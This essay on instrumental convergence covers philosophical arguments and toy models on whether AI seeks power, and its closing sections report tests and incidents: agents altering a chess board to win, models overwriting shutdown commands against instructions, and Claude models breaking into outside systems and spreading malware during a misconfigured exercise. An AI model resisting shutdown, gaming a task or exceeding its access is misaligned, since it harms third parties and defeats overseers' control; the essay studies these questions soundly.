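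Competition between companies need not change this. Airlines compete, but flying has become safer because passengers want to be safe. The bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie in 1988 exposed failures in the airline's security, and the legal settlements contributed to its bankruptcy. The comparison works less well if the people an AI system harms are not the company's customers, since they can't punish the company by buying from someone else.

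Boudry and Friederich do not claim that domesticated AI would be safe. People have bred some dogs to be vicious, and an army could do the same with AI. They also agree with Hendrycks that AI systems could become very dangerous if they "went feral", copying themselves and competing without human control. There is some evidence for this from software. Boudry's *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* describes Tierra, a closed digital world where small programs copy themselves and compete for memory and processing time. Parasites and deception evolved there without anyone designing them.

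The biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels object to the comparison with farm animals. They argue that breeding cows for milk does not make them better at escaping, but AI developers select for cognitive ability, and people control animals largely because people are cleverer. Boudry replies that programmers have improved chess computers for decades, far beyond the level of any human player, without making them harder to control.

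The reply counts against the idea that ability alone brings a wish to escape. It counts less against instrumental convergence, because an ordinary chess program can only choose moves on a board. None of those moves protects its power supply, so even a program whose only goal was to win could not act on its reasons for staying switched on.

Boudry and Friederich set instrumental convergence aside in their paper as a separate argument. Boudry has since called the argument weak and speculative. He thinks a desire for self-preservation or dominance must come from either direct programming or thousands of generations of blind selection. The computer scientist Stuart Russell thinks there is a third source.

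### Russell's coffee robot

LeCun shared the Scientific American article online in 2019, and Russell was among those who replied. *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* reproduces the exchange. Russell describes a robot whose only reward comes from fetching coffee. A person nearby might switch it off before it finishes, and the robot has a button that would disable the person.

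Suppose the coffee is worth 1 to the robot and there is a 1% chance that the person will switch it off. The robot can expect 0.99 if it leaves the button alone and 1 if it presses it. Pressing is the better plan, even though nobody gave the robot a survival instinct, a dislike of people or a wish for power.

Zador objected that real robots would face consequences, because people might retaliate or build other robots to protect themselves. He argued that if pressing the button brought a 5% chance that someone would stop the robot, its expected reward would be only 0.95, so it should leave the button alone. He added that an all-powerful robot would have gentler options, such as putting an impenetrable force field around its off switch. Russell pointed out that a robot nobody can switch off is one of the things people are trying to avoid.

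LeCun replied that the robot would lose interest in survival once it had delivered the coffee. He also argued that designers would include safeguards in its objective and add more when problems appeared, much as societies use laws to restrain people and companies. If those safeguards failed, he said, a second machine built only to stop the first would win, given similar computing power. He compared Russell's robot to a car without brakes, which would be dangerous but which nobody would be stupid enough to build.

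A safeguard can work in the example. If the designers subtract 10 points for disabling a person, pressing the button is worth −9. But if they forget to penalise locking the person out of the room, locking the door is worth 1, and the robot locks it. Russell thinks designers will keep leaving things out. LeCun mentioned that Facebook, where he worked, had stopped maximising clicks several years earlier. Russell took this as support for his view, because a very powerful system had been pursuing the wrong objective until people corrected it.

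The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, who moderated much of the discussion, concluded that the dispute came down to whether people could give machines the right values. He suggested that LeCun and Zador might be satisfied with a 99.9% chance of success, but Russell would not. TurnTrout, in *Review of Debate on Instrumental Convergence*, argues that the participants should have debated how likely it is that seeking power is an AI's best plan, or that the AI learns to seek it, given the real world and the objectives it might plausibly have.

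### Why evidence about drives leaves means largely untouched

The coffee robot in Russell's argument has no acquisitive drive, so finding that intelligent animals have weak acquisitive drives would not affect the argument. That finding would remove the separate worry that any sufficiently intelligent machine will come to value power for its own sake.

Animals can take a lot of resources in total even if their drive to acquire them is weak. People use at least a quarter of the potential plant growth on land, though hardly anyone wants plant growth for its own sake. The Ngogo chimpanzees gained territory whether or not they wanted it.

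Intelligence could weaken an animal's drive to acquire things without reducing how much it acquires. If animals that hoard food came to understand that food is scarce in winter, they might keep storing it even as natural selection weakened their urge to do so. A biologist who measured only the urge would wrongly conclude that the more intelligent animals were less acquisitive.

LeCun did use animals in one argument about means. He said that instrumental goals must be much weaker than built-in ones, because otherwise orangutans would try to dominate one another. This is weak evidence, because dominance would be of little use to an orangutan. A male that beat every rival would still have to search a large forest for its own fruit. Instrumental convergence predicts acquisition only where the agent can see that it is worth the effort and risk.

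Humans are a better test because they can plan for years and often have strong instrumental goals. Many people spend 40 hours a week at jobs they would leave if they no longer needed the money. Yet most of them don't try to become as rich as possible, which is harder to explain if resources help with almost every goal.

### Useful to have but not worth pursuing

The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow uses a similar example in *Instrumental Divergence* (2024). He accepts that being a billionaire might help with many of his goals, but says he is not at all likely to try to become one because the attempt would take too much time and might fail. Something can be valuable to have without being rational to pursue. Bostrom argues from what would be valuable for an AI to have to what would be rational for it to pursue, but only the latter predicts what the AI will do.

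Gallow also imagines a superintelligent agent whose only goal is to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible. Building better technology or collecting resources would delay the delivery. Russell's coffee robot has almost the same goal, but it can protect itself by pressing a button and lose nothing, while the milk robot would have to delay its delivery to do so.

To see whether any means are useful in general, Gallow supposes we know nothing about what the agent wants and gives each possible outcome a random value, independent of the others. In any single choice between two actions, the agent is then equally likely to prefer either one. This holds even if one action is seizing resources, because the agent is as likely to dislike the results as to like them.

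Gallow finds three biases when there are more than two options or several steps. The first favours actions that leave less to chance. An action with one certain outcome may have a very high or very low value to the agent. The value of an action with four equally likely outcomes is the average of their values, so it tends to be middling. Our uncertainty about that value, measured by its standard deviation, is half as large as for the action with one outcome. Middling options are less often the best of three or more. In one of Gallow's illustrations, the chances of three actions being chosen are 38%, 33% and 29%, so the bias can be quite small.

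The second bias is towards keeping one's desires. Suppose an agent can either keep its desires and then choose between prizes A and B, or change its desires in a way that guarantees it will choose A. The three possible results are A with the old desires, B with the old desires, and A with the new ones. If each is equally likely to be the agent's favourite, the agent will keep its desires two-thirds of the time. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* disputes even this item on Bostrom's list, arguing that rationality does not require an agent to preserve its goals.

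The third bias is towards actions that allow more choices later. Suppose an agent sees five prizes, one a day, and each day must either take that day's prize or wait for the next. If it has no reason to hurry, it will wait on the first day four times out of five, because the first prize has only a one-in-five chance of being its favorite.

Gallow shows that this need not be a preference for power or survival, though it sounds like one. An agent might have to choose between safety, which ends the game, and Russian roulette, which gives it the same choice again if it survives. More choices can follow roulette than safety, so an agent with random desires is more likely to play. Gallow finds no general bias towards survival or acquiring resources, and concludes that the biases he does find give only weak support to Bostrom's fear of catastrophe.

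How much this reassures us depends on whether an AI's desires would be random in the way Gallow assumes. An agent that wants coffee values nearly every future with coffee above nearly every future without it, so learning that it likes one future with coffee tells us a lot about the others. Gallow rules this out by assuming that an agent's desires for different futures are independent. When many futures share the thing an agent wants, actions that make all of them more likely are useful to it. Gallow acknowledges that training an AI for a task might make it want to do that task, but sets this possibility aside.

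This objection doesn't undermine his distinction between having and pursuing. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, similarly argues that fears of AI disempowering humanity depend on a strong version of instrumental convergence, which neither the leading informal argument nor the mathematical theorems establish. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* finds some truth in the claim that power is a convergent goal, but notes that we can't always tell which of two options gives an agent more power without knowing what it wants. The claim is more predictive for agents with a good chance of gaining nearly absolute power. Orangutans and most people have no such chance, so their behaviour would be a poor guide to that of a very powerful machine.

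### Whether goals can be satisfied

Heylighen thinks richer goals make an organism less acquisitive, because its many values hold one another in check. For example, a hungry person eats without restraint, but remembers wanting to lose weight once the hunger eases. He also applies the frame problem to broad instrumental goals, arguing that a paperclip maker that tried to eliminate every obstacle would have to consider an endless list of them, including termites, sunspots, rust and nesting birds.

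The second argument proves too much, since it would also imply that people can't fit a good lock without first listing every way they could lose their belongings. An agent needs to deal only with the obstacles that are worth the trouble, and it can handle some of them badly and still acquire a great deal.

A simple invented model tests the first argument. An agent has n separate goals, and spending x units of resources on one of them gains it ln(1 + x), the natural logarithm of 1 + x. The first units help a lot and later ones help less and less. Every unit costs 0.25 to get, so the agent's total gain is

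n × (ln(1 + x) − 0.25x)

The agent should keep adding resources to each goal until the gain from another small amount only equals what the agent gives up to acquire it. With x units in a goal, the rate of gain is 1 ÷ (1 + x), which falls to the break-even rate of 0.25 when x is 3. An agent with one goal therefore takes 3 units and an agent with ten takes 30, so richer goals make this agent take more.

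By contrast, an agent with a single goal might gain 1 from every unit, however many it already has. After deducting 0.25 for acquiring the unit, it is always 0.75 better off, so it takes everything available. The table shows what happens with other deductions.

| Cost per unit | One goal with falling gains | Ten goals with falling gains | One goal with constant gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 1 | 10 | Everything |
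| 0.25 | 3 | 30 | Everything |
| 0.05 | 19 | 190 | Everything |

Whether an agent's goals can be satisfied matters more than how many it has. Going from one goal to ten multiplies the resources it takes by ten, but replacing a goal for which the benefit of more resources levels off with one for which it doesn't removes the limit on how much it takes. Even the first kind of goal is never completely satisfied. The agent stops when getting more resources is no longer worth the effort, so it takes more if it finds easier ways to get them.

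Adding other goals doesn't necessarily restrain an insatiable one. An agent with nine goals that level off and one that doesn't will still take everything and use it all for the tenth goal, because using more for any of the others always gains less. Heylighen's moderating effect appears only if some of the goals count against taking things. An agent that disliked depriving others might lose 0.50 in value for each unit it took, instead of 0.25. With ten goals that level off, it would then take 10 units instead of 30. The insatiable agent with the same dislike would still take everything unless its total loss exceeded 1 per unit.

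Even a goal with a clear end can leave some reason to take more. A robot that wants to deliver one cup of coffee may not be certain it has succeeded. Suppose there is a 1% chance that it failed, and each check halves that chance. The first check is worth 0.005 of a cup, the second 0.0025 and the third 0.00125. If making a check is as bad as losing 0.001 of a cup, the robot should make three and stop. If checks had no downside, it would never have a reason to stop.

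The model leaves out rivals, risk and the effort of thinking, and real agents may not maximise anything so neatly. It also doesn't show which kind of goal AI systems will have. Developers usually give them tasks that can be finished, such as repairing a program, but a task like "make as much money as possible" has no obvious end.

### AI agents that exceed their limits to finish a task

Since 2025, researchers have been able to test AI agents directly for instrumental behaviour. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), which compares research on AI scheming with early claims about language in apes, describes two such tests. In one, agents that had to beat a powerful chess program occasionally altered the board in their own favour, especially if the instructions said that they could not win by normal play. In the other, models working through maths problems sometimes overwrote the shutdown command,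 despite being told to let themselves be shut down.

The chess result contrasts with Boudry's point about chess computers. The agents had much the same aim as an ordinary chess program, but they could also edit files, which gave them more ways to win. Boudry explains apparent misbehaviour in language models differently. He argues that they learned from human writing, and that when a test puts them in a story about a rogue AI, they continue the story.

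*Instrumental Choices* (2026) tested agents under more realistic conditions, varying how clear the instructions were, whether anyone was monitoring, and whether the honest way to finish the task was blocked. Agents sometimes broke instructions because it was useful, but this was relatively rare and did not necessarily involve a plan against human interests. With 168 samples per model, a model that misbehaved 1% of the time would have an 18% chance of showing no misbehavior, and companies run agents far more than 168 times.

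Other tests score what models write about topics like evading shutdown or copying themselves. *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (2026) uses one of these tests but cautions that a model's answers do not establish that it has the corresponding goal. Actions are better evidence, and the best-documented examples come from accidents.

In September 2026 the AI company Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. The models were doing cybersecurity exercises in which they had to break into a machine and find a hidden piece of information. Their instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a setup error gave them access to the real internet.

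In the most serious incident, a model called Claude Mythos 5 needed a phone number to register an email address, so it looked for money to buy a number. When that failed, it found another way to register, published malicious software that 15 systems installed, and used login details from one of them to enter a security company's database. Nothing suggests that it sought money or a phone number for any other purpose, so this looks like a chain of instrumental goals.

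In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models had written that they were in a simulation. By September it had concluded that this was too generous. Researchers reran parts of the Mythos 5 incident with clearer signs that the systems were real. The model became more likely to acknowledge possible harm but mostly carried on, stopping only when the evidence was unmistakable. Anthropic now attributes the incidents to recklessness in pursuing a task and to biased reasoning, in which the models interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing. It found no sign of goals beyond the assigned task or of attempts to evade oversight.

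If this is right, the incidents support Russell's main point, since the models did harm without any apparent drive for power. They also partly support LeCun, who expected a machine to pursue survival and other means only until its task ended. But LeCun's analogy was a car with brakes, and these models were running without the cybersecurity safeguards that Anthropic puts on its public products. That is usual in such exercises, but a mistake had also removed the barrier that was supposed to make it safe.

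The incidents are weaker evidence about ordinary use, because the exercises told the models to attack something. Anthropic thinks similar behaviour is unlikely when nobody has asked for a cyberattack. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the exercise allowed the attack. It attacked much less often in reruns that included clues that the attack wasn't allowed. An internal research model stopped when it realised that the systems were real, though it continued the attack in most reruns.

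Anthropic then built a simulated exercise that the models could not solve without going beyond its limits. Finding one piece of information is a goal with a clear end, but a model that can't reach it by permitted means may keep looking for other ways. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, compared with about 30% for two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. Anthropic credits some of the improvement to training that rewards a model for stopping when a task is impossible.

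A second simulation separates the effects of training and ability more clearly. It let models attack a simplified copy of Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models. None of the eight standard Claude models, including Claude Opus 4.8, did so in any run. A version of Opus 4.8 that Anthropic had deliberately trained to be more willing to cheat on tasks attacked in 38% of runs.
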